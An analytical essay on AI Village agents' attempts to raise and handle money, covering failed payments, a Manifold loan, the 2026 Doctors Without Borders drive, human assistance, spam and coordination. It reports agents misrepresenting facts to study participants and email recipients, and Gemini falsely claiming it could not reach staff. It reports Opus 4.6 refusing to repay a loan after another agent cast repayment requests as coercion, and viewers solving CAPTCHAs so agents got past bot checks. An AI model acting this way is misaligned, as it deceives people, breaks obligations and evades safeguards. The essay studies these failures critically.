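The pizzas were leftovers from a running group that had been sitting nearby, out of earshot, and had nothing to do with the event. There were three pizzas according to the AI Village post and two according to the goal page, but according to both, the agents had not bought them. One attendee told Opus so in the chat that evening: "You didn't order anything, none of us went out for any". Opus had tried to order cheese pizza, so without this message it could easily have concluded that the cheese pizza at the event was its order.

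Neither account explains how far Opus got with its order or how it planned to pay. It had no funds, so it could not have paid for the pizza itself, but it could have asked one of the 23 people in the park to order and pay.

### Advertisements and an order from o3 to itself

A week into the merchandise competition, on 3 July 2025, the agents learned that they had no money for paid advertising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless planned a Google Ads campaign for the shop. The campaign never launched, and Sonnet seems to have realized this only later. AI Digest's AI-written summary does not explain what stopped it, though the lack of a budget would have been enough. The summary also doesn't mention a card that Google could have charged.

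Sonnet could never have afforded the advertisements. Its false belief that they were running may have done more harm than their absence, because it gave Sonnet less reason to look for another way to reach customers.

On the last day of the contest, o3 tried to place an order with its own shop but could not get the payment details to load before the 1 pm deadline. This is the clearest case of an agent failing at the payment step. It is unclear from the summary whose payment details o3 wanted to use. The summary is also unreliable on o3's shop, since it lists no sales for o3, while Binksmith counted eight orders.

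The purchase would not have changed the result. o3 made an average profit of just under $5 an order, so it needed about 18 more orders to overtake Opus. Each order would have cost the buyer about $14, so o3 would have lost money if it had been spending its own. The tactic made sense only if someone else paid and the judges considered only the shop's profit.

o3 also went through the checkout of Opus's shop to investigate the "mystery discount", supposedly 38.5%, and then published an article to debunk it. The summary doesn't record a purchase here, and o3 wouldn't have needed one, because a checkout normally shows the price before the customer pays.

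Even an agent with its own money would probably have needed a person's help to spend it. While organising the event, the agents had struggled to open accounts on sites that required a phone number or personal identification. The Claude models were reluctant to declare that they were not robots, and most of the agents failed CAPTCHAs. o3 could not send invitations through the event service Partiful because it could not complete a text-message check. A bank or card company would presumably require at least as much proof of identity as Partiful did.

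### Payment for people in a study

In September 2025, staff asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, and they wanted 126 responses. Staff stepped in to prevent them from misleading participants about payment and whether an ethics board had approved the study. Tekofsky describes the misleading claims as unintentional.

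She does not report how much the participants would have expected to be paid, but even a dollar for each of the 126 responses would have totaled $126, and she mentions no fund that could have covered it. The agents may have believed they had a budget, as o3 had in May. They could also have copied the offer of payment common in recruitment notices without thinking about where the money would come from.

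An empty promise of this kind is worse than an imaginary venue budget. The search for a venue mostly wasted the agents' own time, and the venue would have asked for payment before letting them in. People who answer a questionnaire do the work first and have no easy way to check whether the organiser can pay. They could have given up their time for a reward that did not exist, and 39 people eventually took part.

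Later models seem less likely to imagine they have money. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. But GPT-5.2 had been in the Village only a short time by then and had not had to organise an event that needed a venue.

### The loan on Manifold

In summer 2026 an agent did get funds it could spend freely, but they were play money borrowed on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet on future events with a currency called mana (Ṁ). AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a post called "The Ṁ5,000 Loan", in whose title an agent admits, in the first person, to betting a stranger's loan on tennis and refusing to repay it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, traces the affair through the Village's recordings and gives the times of the main messages.

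Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, took the loan from a Manifold user named Bayesian, with repayment due on 7 August. Each agent had its own goal at the time, and Opus 4.6's was financial. floomf2653 does not give the interest rate, but Opus 4.6 later put the repayment at Ṁ5,150, so the interest was probably a few per cent.

Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Sinner, then realised that it had imagined him winning two Grand Slam titles. On the morning of 6 August, the day before the deadline, it noted in its private reasoning that all its mana was tied up in bets it couldn't readily cash out. It seriously considered selling the Sinner bets at a loss. floomf2653 takes this as evidence that Opus 4.6 still intended to repay, which seems right, since the agent had no other obvious reason to accept a loss that day.

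Early that afternoon, someone broke into its Manifold account and sent most of the mana away. Observers later judged this to be "white hat" hacking, meaning the intruder intended no harm. It is not clear how the intruder got in. The break-in shows why staff had been wary of giving the first agents bank accounts.

About half an hour later, a user named crthpl asked Opus 4.6, through another agent, to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed request, which was sensible so soon after a break-in, but it did send Ṁ100 as a partial payment.

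Meanwhile GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was to look after the well-being of AIs, had been reading the messages from Manifold users. At 3:24 pm it warned the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" against Opus 4.6. At 3:57, Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

Manifold users kept asking Opus 4.6 to repay the loan, and most of those who wrote had a stake in the outcome, according to floomf2653. Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message and gives the mana to the recipient, so Opus 4.6 received Ṁ10 with each complaint. One user, JimAusman, sent it Ṁ5,000 and asked it to use the gift to pay off the loan. A draft article by three of the agents described these payments as the community restoring Opus 4.6's funds after the attack, and put the new balance at more than Ṁ5,800.

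On the morning of 7 August, a user named aydi offered to replace the mana that Opus 4.6 would have to send and to cover the interest. Claude Opus 4.5, which handled some of the messages, thought this was another attempt at manipulation. Just after noon, Opus 4.6 ruled out any further payment, even if aydi sent it the full amount first. It said that paying Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

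None of the obstacles from 2025 applied by then. Opus 4.6 knew its balance, had enough mana to repay the loan, and could send it directly to the lender, as it had done with the Ṁ100. It had been wrong about the tennis, but the gift had made up for that mistake. The loan remained unpaid because the agent decided not to repay it.

floomf2653 puts much of the blame on GLM-5.2, for treating every request to repay as coercion. The timing supports this, and so does the new line in Opus 4.6's memory, which echoes the warning that GLM-5.2 had sent half an hour earlier. The break-in may also have been enough on its own to make Opus 4.6 suspicious of everyone who wrote to it. Either way, the suspicion was a poor reason to withhold the money. Someone who pushes an agent to pay a stranger may be a thief, but these users wanted it to pay Bayesian, whom it owed.

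At the end, Opus 4.6 gave a different reason, which was that repayment would reduce its balance. That is true, but it treats the borrowed mana as the agent's own and leaves out the debt. Repaying a loan reduces the borrower's balance and debt by the same amount, so it leaves the borrower no poorer overall, apart from any interest.

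## The 2026 charity drive: newer agents and a closed chat

On 2 April 2026, a year after the first charity drive began, Binksmith gave a new team of agents the same goal. In his kickoff message, which opens AI Digest's goal page, he told them that the Village had started with this task and that staff wanted to "see how far you get this time". He also recommended a charity that was "widely known and recognizable".

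The Village had many more agents by then, but Binksmith kept most of them out of the drive so that the team would be the same size as the first one. The others spent the three weeks on a role-playing game in their own chat room. The fundraisers were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined for the last few days. The agents sometimes described the team in public as larger than it was. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, a post on the programmers' site DEV, counts 12 agents, roughly the number in the whole Village.

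### A famous charity

The agents chose Doctors Without Borders, also known by its French initials MSF, which provides medical care in wars, epidemics and natural disasters. Opus 4.6 opened a donation page on Every.org the same day, with a target of $5,000.

This followed the staff's advice, since few charities are better known. It also meant giving up the first drive's main argument. The 2025 agents had picked charities recommended by GiveWell and could tell donors roughly what it cost to save a child's life. The appeal on the new page, claude.opus.46.model's *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), mentions surgery, vaccinations, clean water and mental health support, but doesn't estimate what a donation would buy.

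The difference mattered on the EA Forum, where the agents again asked for money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) wrote in an open discussion thread that MSF's work was among the best uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", without naming any such analysis. A forum user replied in the thread and pointed the agents to the site's rules. The user thought the agents' comments might count as spam, and might also be off topic because the agents had not made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Gemini posted two updates on the total in the same thread, and readers downvoted both.

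### $510 from 17 donors

Those updates are still useful because, together with the agents' posts on DEV and the AI-written summary on the goal page, they show how the total grew.

| Date | Day of the Village | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 367 | $65 | 2 |
| 7 April | 371 | $115 | 3 |
| 9 April | 373 | $205 | 5 |
| 10 April | 374 | $235 | 6 |
| 14 April | 378 | $300 | not given |
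| 14 April or later | not given | $320 | 12 |
| Later in April | not given | $330 | 13 |
| Later in April | not given | $350 | 14 |
| 24 April | 388 | $510 | 17 |

The first two rows come from Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), the agent's account on the EA Forum. On 10 April, the same agent told DEV readers in gemini-3-1-pro's *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed* that the campaign would end at 2 pm that day. But it continued for two more weeks, during which more than half of the money came in.

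The donors gave an average of $30 each. The six who took the total from $235 to $320 averaged about $14, while the last three gave $160 between them. With so few gifts, one large donation could make a slow week look successful.

The charity's Every.org page lists *AI Village Turns 1* (2026) at $505 from 16 supporters, slightly less than the final total. The agents also accepted gifts through DonorDrive, MSF's own fundraising system, and added the two totals. A single $5 gift through DonorDrive would explain the difference in both money and donors, but no source confirms such a gift.

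The $510 is about 26% of what the first drive raised. The number of donors fell from 26 to 17, but the average donation per donor fell more sharply, from about $76 to $30. If the 17 donors had given $76 each, the second drive would have raised about $1,300. The 2025 page for Helen Keller International also had 17 supporters, who gave $1,481.

### Websites, games and 187,270 comments

The agents made most of their campaign material after 14 April, according to the AI-written summary. They made a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game about MSF and a memory game about medical supplies. They also wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation, and a poem that would unlock once the total reached $500. They set up a live question-and-answer page for donors, which may have been the closest equivalent to the previous year's open chat. Tekofsky also lists a quiz about the Village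 and recommends Opus's promotional video.

Gemini tried to raise the last part of the money with a 48-hour challenge, which it announced on DEV in gemini-3-1-pro's *Sprint to $500* (2026) when the total was $330. When the total reached $350, it offered donors free code reviews and custom scripts in gemini-3-1-pro's *New YouTube Video* (2026). The offer suited a site full of programmers, and an AI agent could deliver it. But there is no sign that anyone accepted it, and four of Gemini's updates on DEV had no comments.

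Some of the agents' work was not aimed at donors. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what the others were doing, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox. In the final days it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages of the website, which made the site accurate as an archive but was unlikely to bring in another donation. Opus 4.7 wrote a series of 33 posts on verification and identity, and in several of them it retracted its earlier claims. According to Tekofsky, Kimi mostly posted on message boards for AI agents and then waited.

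Those message boards were new. In 2026 several websites let AI agents post for other agents to read, and Tekofsky says most of the fundraising promotion went to AIs. The most extreme example was ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. Its 37 writers had produced 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments, and Opus had written all but 190 of the comments.

Opus had therefore left an average of 56 comments for every post on the site. To do this during the drive, it would have had to post a comment about every two seconds the whole time the Village was running. An agent that takes one action at a time can't work that fast, so Opus presumably wrote a program to post them. Tekofsky does not say what the comments contained or whether any other writers answered.

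Sonnet 4.6 promoted the drive on 4claw, a version of the anonymous message board 4chan for AI agents. Tekofsky thinks Sonnet 4.6 wrote the campaign's best slogans, though few people would have seen them there.

The agents had several reasons to seek out this audience. They had recently spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and carried on in the same way. Binksmith explains that they also needed staff approval to write to human strangers but not to AIs, which made other AIs easier to reach. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro lists the agents' websites among the places where the team could keep posting while it waited for approvals. The wait can explain only part of the pattern, because the AI-written summary dates the approval tool to 14 April, when the drive was already half over.

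Websites for people were also less open to AI agents. Gemini tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI, and expressed annoyance when it found that its writing did not look human.

AI agents generally have no money to give, so the appeals could work only if the agents that read them passed the message to their owners. On 10 April, Gemini urged fellow agents to keep "telling your humans to donate". At least one gift came from an agent and a person together. Their message on Every.org is signed by another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and its "principal", the person it works for, and expresses thanks for an earlier Village goal that let them talk with the agents. Another late donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

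Neither of these two gifts, from a total of 17 donors, is evidence that the 187,270 comments persuaded anyone. The first donor credited a conversation in their message, and the second had already helped Gemini with its account.

### AI Digest's explanation

Tekofsky blames the lower total mainly on human viewers losing interest. She says they had less to do because they could no longer write to the agents in the chat, and that a fundraiser run by agents was less of a novelty by 2026, when many people were using AI agents at work.

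The donors' messages support her view of who gives. On Every.org, five of the visible messages contain more than a link, and all five address the agents or praise their work. One donor calls them "precious", and another wrote them a poem. Only two of the five also mention the charity's merits. These donors were fans, as in 2025, so a smaller or less devoted audience would have raised less.

It is harder to tell whether the audience had shrunk, because Tekofsky gives no figures for visitors or viewers in either year. The number of donors fell by about a third, which fits her explanation, but the average gift also fell by about 60%, which a smaller audience would not by itself explain. People who had chatted with the agents for weeks may have felt more attached to them and given more. One or two large gifts may also have raised the 2025 average.

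AI Digest's own publicity had also changed, which Tekofsky does not discuss. The two drives began at a similar pace. In 2025 the agents had raised $300 after about a week, and the rest came after Binksmith's launch post introduced the drive to AI Digest's readers. In 2026 they had raised $205 on the eighth day, but no similar jump followed. AI Village's Substack archive has no article between 25 March and 27 May 2026, when Tekofsky's review of the finished drive came out, though staff may have promoted the fundraiser on Twitter or in their Discord group.

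The subtitle of Tekofsky's review, "It helps if your donors are human", suggests another explanation, that the agents spent their effort on the wrong audience. She mentions this as a difference between the years but doesn't list it as a cause of the lower total. It probably lost them some donations, since they could have spent their time on ClawPrint reaching people instead. But the agents turned more towards people after 14 April, and the pace of donations did not improve. They raised $300 in the first 12 days and $210 in the last 11.

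### What changed between the two drives

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four at a time, seven models in all | Four newer models, six in the last days |
| Messages from viewers in the chat | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Writing to strangers | No approval needed | Staff approval needed |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Length | 38 days, 28 of them weekdays | 23 days, 17 of them weekdays |
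| Session hours on the timeline | 66 | 93 |
| AI Digest article during the drive | Yes | None in the Substack archive |
| Promotion | Mostly to people | Mostly to other AIs |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Total | $1,984 | $510 |

The comparison between the two drives depends on how time is measured. The second drive was shorter and raised $22 a day, 42% of the first drive's $52. By the session hours in the timeline, it did much worse, raising about $5.50 an hour against $30. But the timeline's 93 hours for the second drive may include weekends. Seventeen weekdays at the usual four hours a day come to 68 hours, which would fit better with Tekofsky's statement that staff wanted a similar number of hours in both years. On 68 hours, the second drive raised $7.50 an hour.

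Calendar days seem the better measure for money from an audience, because people can donate at any time. The Village's running time matters more for how much the agents can produce.

All the differences in the table occurred together, and there was only one drive under each set of conditions. Better models and perhaps more hours should have helped the newer agents, while the closed chat, the approval rule and the shorter calendar probably hurt. The change of charity could have helped or hurt, since MSF is more familiar to the general public but may have appealed less to the effective altruists among AI Digest's readers. The agents had also misread the 2025 result as $232, as they later admitted in gemini-3-1-pro's *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (2026), so from 10 to 14 April they thought they had already beaten it. Better models may have greatly increased the amount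 raised while the other changes reduced it by even more, or they may have made no difference to the $510 total.

Tekofsky asks whether the 2025 models were better at fundraising and answers "Obviously not!" She is probably right about their general ability, but the drive can't settle the question. The older team did better at attracting Twitter followers, with Claude 3.7 gaining hundreds while GPT-5.4 ended up with barely ten. That comparison is also flawed, because the two models come from different companies and Claude 3.7 had a chat full of viewers who could follow its account.

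Staff could have learned more by giving some of the older agents in the other room their own donation page. Both teams would then have worked in the same month with the same rules and publicity, though they would have competed for the same viewers. Staff could also have roughly tested Tekofsky's first reason by opening the chat for half of the drive. Neither change could have measured the effect of novelty because, as she points out, no one can repeat the first fundraiser by AI agents.

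The comparison is more informative about the steps of fundraising than about the models. In 2025 the agents struggled to share an image with one another. A year later they could build a website, make videos, program games, and fix a page within minutes when a viewer found a fault. They were still poor at getting people to see any of it. A Twitter account had ten followers and readers voted down a forum thread, which suggests that very few new people reached the donation page. The trouble therefore seems to have begun before "conversion", the step from visitor to donor, which the AI-written summary describes as the campaign's main obstacle. The sources give no count of visitors to the site.

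### The cost of running the agents

In June 2026 Binksmith said the Village cost around $10,000 a month in AI models and infrastructure. At that rate, running the whole Village for the 23 days of the drive would have cost about $7,600, or 15 times what the charity received. That figure overstates the cost of the fundraiser because it includes all the agents, even those playing the role-playing game. The Village had more than 15 agents, so an equal share for the four fundraisers would be at most about $2,000, or about four times the donations. The newest models may cost more than an equal share, and the estimate excludes staff time.

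The first drive had cost a little more than twice what it raised, so the ratio probably got worse.

AI Digest does not seem to have run another goal of this kind since. The article titles on its home page include no later charity drive or shop, and the only one about an agent's finances concerns the play-money loan on Manifold. The latest dated title covers July 2026. The agents get a new goal nearly every week and many goals never get an article, so a small drive or shop could be missing from the list.

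## What people did for the agents, and where staff stepped in

People helped the agents in all three fundraising and sales runs. To earn money online, an agent needs an identity that websites accept, accounts on those sites, a page where people can give or buy, publicity, a way to take payment, and someone to notice when any of this breaks. The agents did most of the writing and building, while people supplied the identities and found many of the faults.

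| Step | 2025 charity drive | 2025 stores | 2026 charity drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff supplied email accounts | Staff supplied email accounts and Binksmith's details for verification | Staff supplied email and GitHub accounts |
| Accounts on other sites | Agents | Agents, but viewers solved CAPTCHAs for the two Claude models | Agents, but a person verified Gemini's Moltbook account |
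| Charity or product, and its page | Agents | Agents, after a viewer helped Opus and staff helped Gemini | Agents, after staff advised a well-known charity |
| Promotion | Agents, plus AI Digest's own publicity | Agents | Agents, with limits on approaching strangers |
| Taking payment | JustGiving | Printful | Every.org and DonorDrive |
| Finding faults | Agents, viewers and staff | Mostly viewers and staff | Agents and one very active supporter |

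The first column may give the agents too much credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the JustGiving page and the Twitter account, but staff don't explain in their reports how it passed any sign-up checks. According to Tekofsky, the Claude models refused to tick "I am not a robot" boxes during that fundraiser, so either these sites had no such box or somebody helped.

### Help from viewers

On the first day of the merchandise competition, all four agents ran into CAPTCHAs while looking at print-on-demand services. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked viewers to solve theirs, and viewers did, according to AI Digest's AI-written summary. o3 was left searching for a toy airplane in a puzzle about claw machines. By asking for help, the Claude models avoided claiming to be human themselves, but they still got past checks meant to block automated users.

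Opus then spent more than 75 minutes stuck on the "Create store" button. It clicked the button repeatedly, looked for errors in the browser's developer console and tried other platforms. On 30 June a viewer called paleink told it that the shop's name was too long. Opus shortened the name to "AIV Store", published a product and reported its first sale the same day. It went on to make a profit of about $8 a day, so another week without a shop would have cost it almost all of its $58 lead over Sonnet.

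Viewers had given similar help during the first charity drive. Several agents kept typing an email's subject into the recipient field, and people in the chat had to intervene repeatedly, according to AI Digest's summary. Claude 3.7 had no addresses for the donors, so it made one up and sent a thank-you email to it. It then tried to debug the failed delivery until a person pointed out that the address did not exist.

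The 2026 agents needed less of this help but still benefited from it. A supporter called Minuteandone tested the campaign's pages and reported that the links under the videos were cut off. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't make a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also suggested that the team build a game, and objected to a page that generated thank-you letters because the letters did not really come from the agents. They wrote that the page "feels kinda like your lying". According to AI Digest's summary, the agents made the repairs within minutes.

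The chat was closed by then, so Minuteandone must have reached the agents some other way, perhaps through GitHub, where the agents kept their projects. The agents didn't need permission to reply to someone who had written to them first.

### Errands and a squirrel market

Viewers also used the open chat to make requests unrelated to the task. In the first session, a viewer called PracticalSlug asked o1 to play Wordle, and o1 guessed "CRADH". Another viewer asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Claude 3.7 built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid, Claude 3.5 watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. Claude 3.5 also briefly investigated the connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game company EA Sports.

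One viewer got the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. Staff seem to blame an anonymous visitor called MelodicBison in the introduction to a copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro's article on LessWrong. Tekofsky writes that staff introduced chat moderation earlier than they had planned.

Nobody has published a count of the hours these errands took. Tekofsky thinks the agents mostly stayed on target, and they also wasted time without viewers' involvement. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith recalled telling them to use the chat instead of writing so many Google Docs for one another. The agents banned Google Docs and started writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where their teammates couldn't open them. The errands may have helped fundraising a little, since a viewer who got a game from an agent had a reason to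 come back, and most donors were viewers.

The worst trolling came on the second day of the merchandise competition, when viewers flooded the chat with invented market news. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a president had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%, that goldfish had risen 9,872%, and that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise over an eavesdropping scandal. Some of these messages came from users called BearSquirrel and SEC Squirrel.

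Gemini immediately dropped its own design. According to the AI-written summary, it switched to squirrels and then to bears, and kept the bears when the supposed demand shifted to goldfish. In its article, Gemini calls this "adapting to clear market demand". According to the summary, Sonnet also came up with an "AI Village Squirrel Squad" shirt, but apparently never put it on sale.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Binksmith, said that in the earlier projects the agents had begun keeping track of which humans to trust and which to ignore. That doesn't seem to have made them suspicious enough to check a claim about goldfish, which would have taken one web search.

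### Gemini's two weeks of "bugs"

Gemini's trouble began on 26 June, when it couldn't get through Printful's sign-up form and blamed Firefox's password manager. Staff later found nothing wrong with the password manager. Gemini opened a shop by about 2 July but could not add a shirt to it. It reported that the "Publish" button did nothing and that a drawing program called XPaint opened whenever it tried to continue. On 8 July it could not find the folder with its designs. The next day it reported that its terminal, its browser and Gmail had all failed.

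Most of these failures came from Gemini clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly, according to the editor's notes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's article. The AI-written summary describes Gmail merging subject lines into the recipient field, which looks very much like the mistake the agents made during the charity drive. But Gemini recorded such failures in its notes as system faults, so each new misclick seemed to confirm that the system was faulty.

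On 9 July Gemini published a plea for help on Telegraph. Carrigan reproduces much of the text in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. Gemini called the article "a message in a bottle" and blamed "catastrophic system failures". It wrote, "I cannot create a product, and I cannot contact the administrators", and asked for human intervention.

The second half of that sentence was false. Gemini had already emailed the staff's help address, and staff had answered, but Gemini ignored the reply and may never have opened it. Carrigan warns against reading such a text as an accurate account of the failure or as evidence of real desperation, and the ignored reply supports the first warning.

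Zak Miller stepped in on 10 July, along with someone Gemini calls Larissa, probably the Larissa Schiavo who had hosted the event in Dolores Park. Miller found that Gemini was misusing the tool that finds a button's position on the screen, and so clicking on the wrong things. They also restarted Gemini's whole system. By the editor's dating, the bear shirt went on sale the same day.

Staff do concede that the part of the scaffold that ran Gemini's terminal had a real problem at some point, although they don't say when or for how long. This makes Gemini's confusion a little more reasonable, since an agent that has met one real bug can't easily tell whether its next problem is another bug or its own mistake. It also makes it harder to tell whether the explanation or the restart, which Gemini got on the same day, led to the shirt being listed. Without this help, Gemini would probably have finished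 the contest with no sales.

The underlying habit persisted. Binksmith writes that staff now remind Gemini models in their prompts to look up an element's coordinates before every click. In 2026 the same agent still produced a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary it believed was in its computer. This time staff asked the other agents to talk to it, and within nine minutes they had persuaded it that nothing was attacking it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that Gemini went back to accepting goals but was no better at achieving them, and that it still mostly misclicks.

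### Closing the chat

Staff closed the chat to viewers partway through the merchandise competition. They don't give the date, but it can't have been before 30 June, because paleink was still advising Opus that day. They reopened the chat on 16 July, after the contest.

The date of the final closure is also uncertain. Binksmith writes that viewers could send messages from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky describes July to September as a period with no humans in the chat. Her start date is too early, because humans were still in the chat in at least the second half of July. AI Digest's timeline entry for mid-August mentions a human who found the right link to a form after the agents had failed to share it for two days. This person could have been a member of staff, but the entry fits Binksmith's dates better.

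Binksmith explains the change by saying that the early agents needed "hand-holding to get anywhere", whereas later ones could work alone. Closing the chat also let staff be more confident that a strategy was the agents' own idea. He admits that they can't be completely sure, because the agents still browse the web and people email them suggestions.

Closing the chat kept squirrel news from reaching the agents, but it also shut out the viewers, who were the best at finding the agents' mistakes. Nobody told the agents that their shirts came in only one size until viewers were back in the chat.

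### Spam and the approval rule

The agents could still email anyone, and in October and November 2025 they started doing so in bulk. Staff had asked them to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

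The agents had built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, declined it in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nonetheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. In later emails, Claude Opus 4.1, which had received one of the rejections, wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

Staff did not stop the emails then. At Christmas they gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike responded furiously in public. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the Village's data in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). The agent had found Pike's address in the record of a change to Go's code, then took several short computer sessions to fill in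 and send the email.

Pike was one of many recipients. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes the Village's summary, which describes "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum.

Willison argued that staff had drawn the wrong lesson from the earlier emails. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he wrote, and the real problem was letting them contact strangers without a person reviewing each message. Binksmith replied that staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and probably should have done so during the poverty goal. He defended giving the agents email accounts, saying they needed them to run a shop or organise an event. Willison came to accept that staff had to give the agents some kind of instruction, since an agent with a browser could open a new account elsewhere.

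The rule became stricter during the 2026 charity drive. About a week in, Binksmith told the agents to do "no unsolicited outreach to humans" and extended this to websites that had shown no interest in their posts. gemini-3-1-pro (2026) reports in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* that it cancelled its plans for IndieHackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, and now regarded Hacker News and the EA Forum as off limits. Moderators on the blogging site Hashnode had deleted another of its posts. The agents therefore planned to concentrate on sites that welcomed AIs, including ClawPrint, where Opus 4.6 was already commenting on hundreds of posts. The rule had helped push the campaign towards an audience of AIs before the approval tool existed.

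That tool arrived on 14 April. Agents had to submit the recipient and text to staff, who could approve or refuse the message. This was close to the human review Willison had wanted, although it still depends on agents obeying their instructions. AI Village's later copy of the FAQ, from when the agents ran eight hours a day, still includes both this rule and the closed chat.

On its first day, a bug stopped every request from getting through, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. From the ban until the repair, the agents could not approach new people for four or five of the drive's 17 weekdays. After that, they had to wait for answers, which were slow according to the AI-written summary. None of the accounts includes the typical wait or the number of refusals.

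Staff approve a message if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. Charity appeals are less likely to pass this test because most of their value goes to someone else. An agent could offer something in return, as Gemini did with its free code reviews, but a plain request for $20 would be hard to justify.

The ban on approaching strangers probably had little effect on donations. The campaign raised about $19 a day between 9 and 14 April, when the ban was in force, and about $21 a day from then until the end. There were too few donors for these figures to rule out a real loss, but the 2025 agents had been free to approach strangers and seem to have raised little from them.

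### How autonomous was the later work?

The agents had more help with their merchandise shops than Tekofsky suggests when she includes the sales among the Village's "almost fully autonomous" later achievements in 2025. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs and got the winning shop open before the chat closed, which she acknowledges in the same review happened only midway through the contest. Staff later had to rescue Gemini.

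The description fits the 2026 drive better. Binksmith says staff normally send a message to start a goal and then one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. The messages from the drive that AI Digest or the agents have published fit that range. But a few short messages can make a large difference. The first one advised the agents to pick a well-known charity, and they did. On 15 April Tekofsky urged them to do more than post links and to "apply all your creativity", and they made most of the websites, videos and games after that. The agents built these themselves, but they might have kept posting links if she had said nothing.

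Tekofsky adds that viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers. This doesn't make the agents' work less autonomous, since an agent can write an appeal alone whoever reads it, but it limits what their results can show about earning money. AI Digest had gathered much of that audience, and people who already liked the agents were easier to persuade than strangers would have been. In 2026 the agents had this audience from the start, and staff decided which strangers they could try to add to it.

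## How the agents worked together and against each other

Four agents at a time ran the first charity drive, but they may not have raised more than one agent alone would have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the first donation page, ran the only lasting Twitter campaign and wrote the last appeal. The others could add to this only if the team divided up the work and shared the results.

### Dividing up the 2025 drive

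The agents split the social media platforms among themselves. For example, o1 got Reddit and Claude 3.7 ran the Twitter account. This was sensible because a new account on any of these sites takes time to build up. Tekofsky counts the split as a sign of emerging collaboration, along with the agents' joint choice of charity and the memes they made for one another's accounts. But after Reddit suspended o1, the team ended up relying on Claude 3.7's Twitter account, which Claude 3.7 could have run alone.

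o3's pictures are a better example of teamwork, since they eventually reached the others and saved them some work, though Claude 3.7 could get pictures out of ChatGPT too.

The agents also kept a shared count of the donations, and more than one of them did the same tracking, although it only required adding two numbers from JustGiving.

### Documents that nobody could open

The agents spent much of their time on planning documents, progress trackers and "insight reports", until staff urged them to do something else. AI Digest's AI-written summary gives a figure of about 47 unnecessary Google Docs, apparently as a joke. The four agents needed some planning, but documents that their teammates couldn't open didn't help them coordinate.

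Typically, an agent set a file so that anyone with the link could view it, but the others got a "Page Not Found" error. The agents checked the permissions, tried private browser windows and wrote to the staff help desk. The links themselves may have been wrong, since Google normally offers visitors who lack permission a page for requesting access, and "not found" suggests a wrong address. In June, during the event project, o3 kept posting cut-off links to the sign-up form, which gave everyone the same kind of error. According to AI Digest's summary of that project, viewers finally taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory. A Google Drive link contains a long string of random characters, and one wrong character breaks it. Nobody has confirmed that mistyped links caused the failures in the charity drive, but they would explain why changing the permissions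 never helped.

The agents also apparently thought for weeks that they all used the same computer, and discovered only on day 35 that each had its own. This may be why the team once switched to LibreOffice files that only the agent that created them could open, since an agent that thought the computer was shared might assume that saving a document was enough to share it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got around Google Drive by sending its banner through LimeWire. A download link was enough for a finished image, but not for a tracker that four agents wanted to keep editing. With less than three hours left on the last day, none of the agents could open the coordination documents, and only o3 could see its own spreadsheets. They posted everything in the chat, which had worked since the first day, and o3 copied the updates by hand.

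The trouble with files continued into the next project. Gemini made art for the agents' story, *Resonance*, and tried to send a picture through the chat as a very long string of text, which the chat cut off. It then emailed another picture to all the agents, who ignored it. Staff found the unshared art on Gemini's hard drive after the event.

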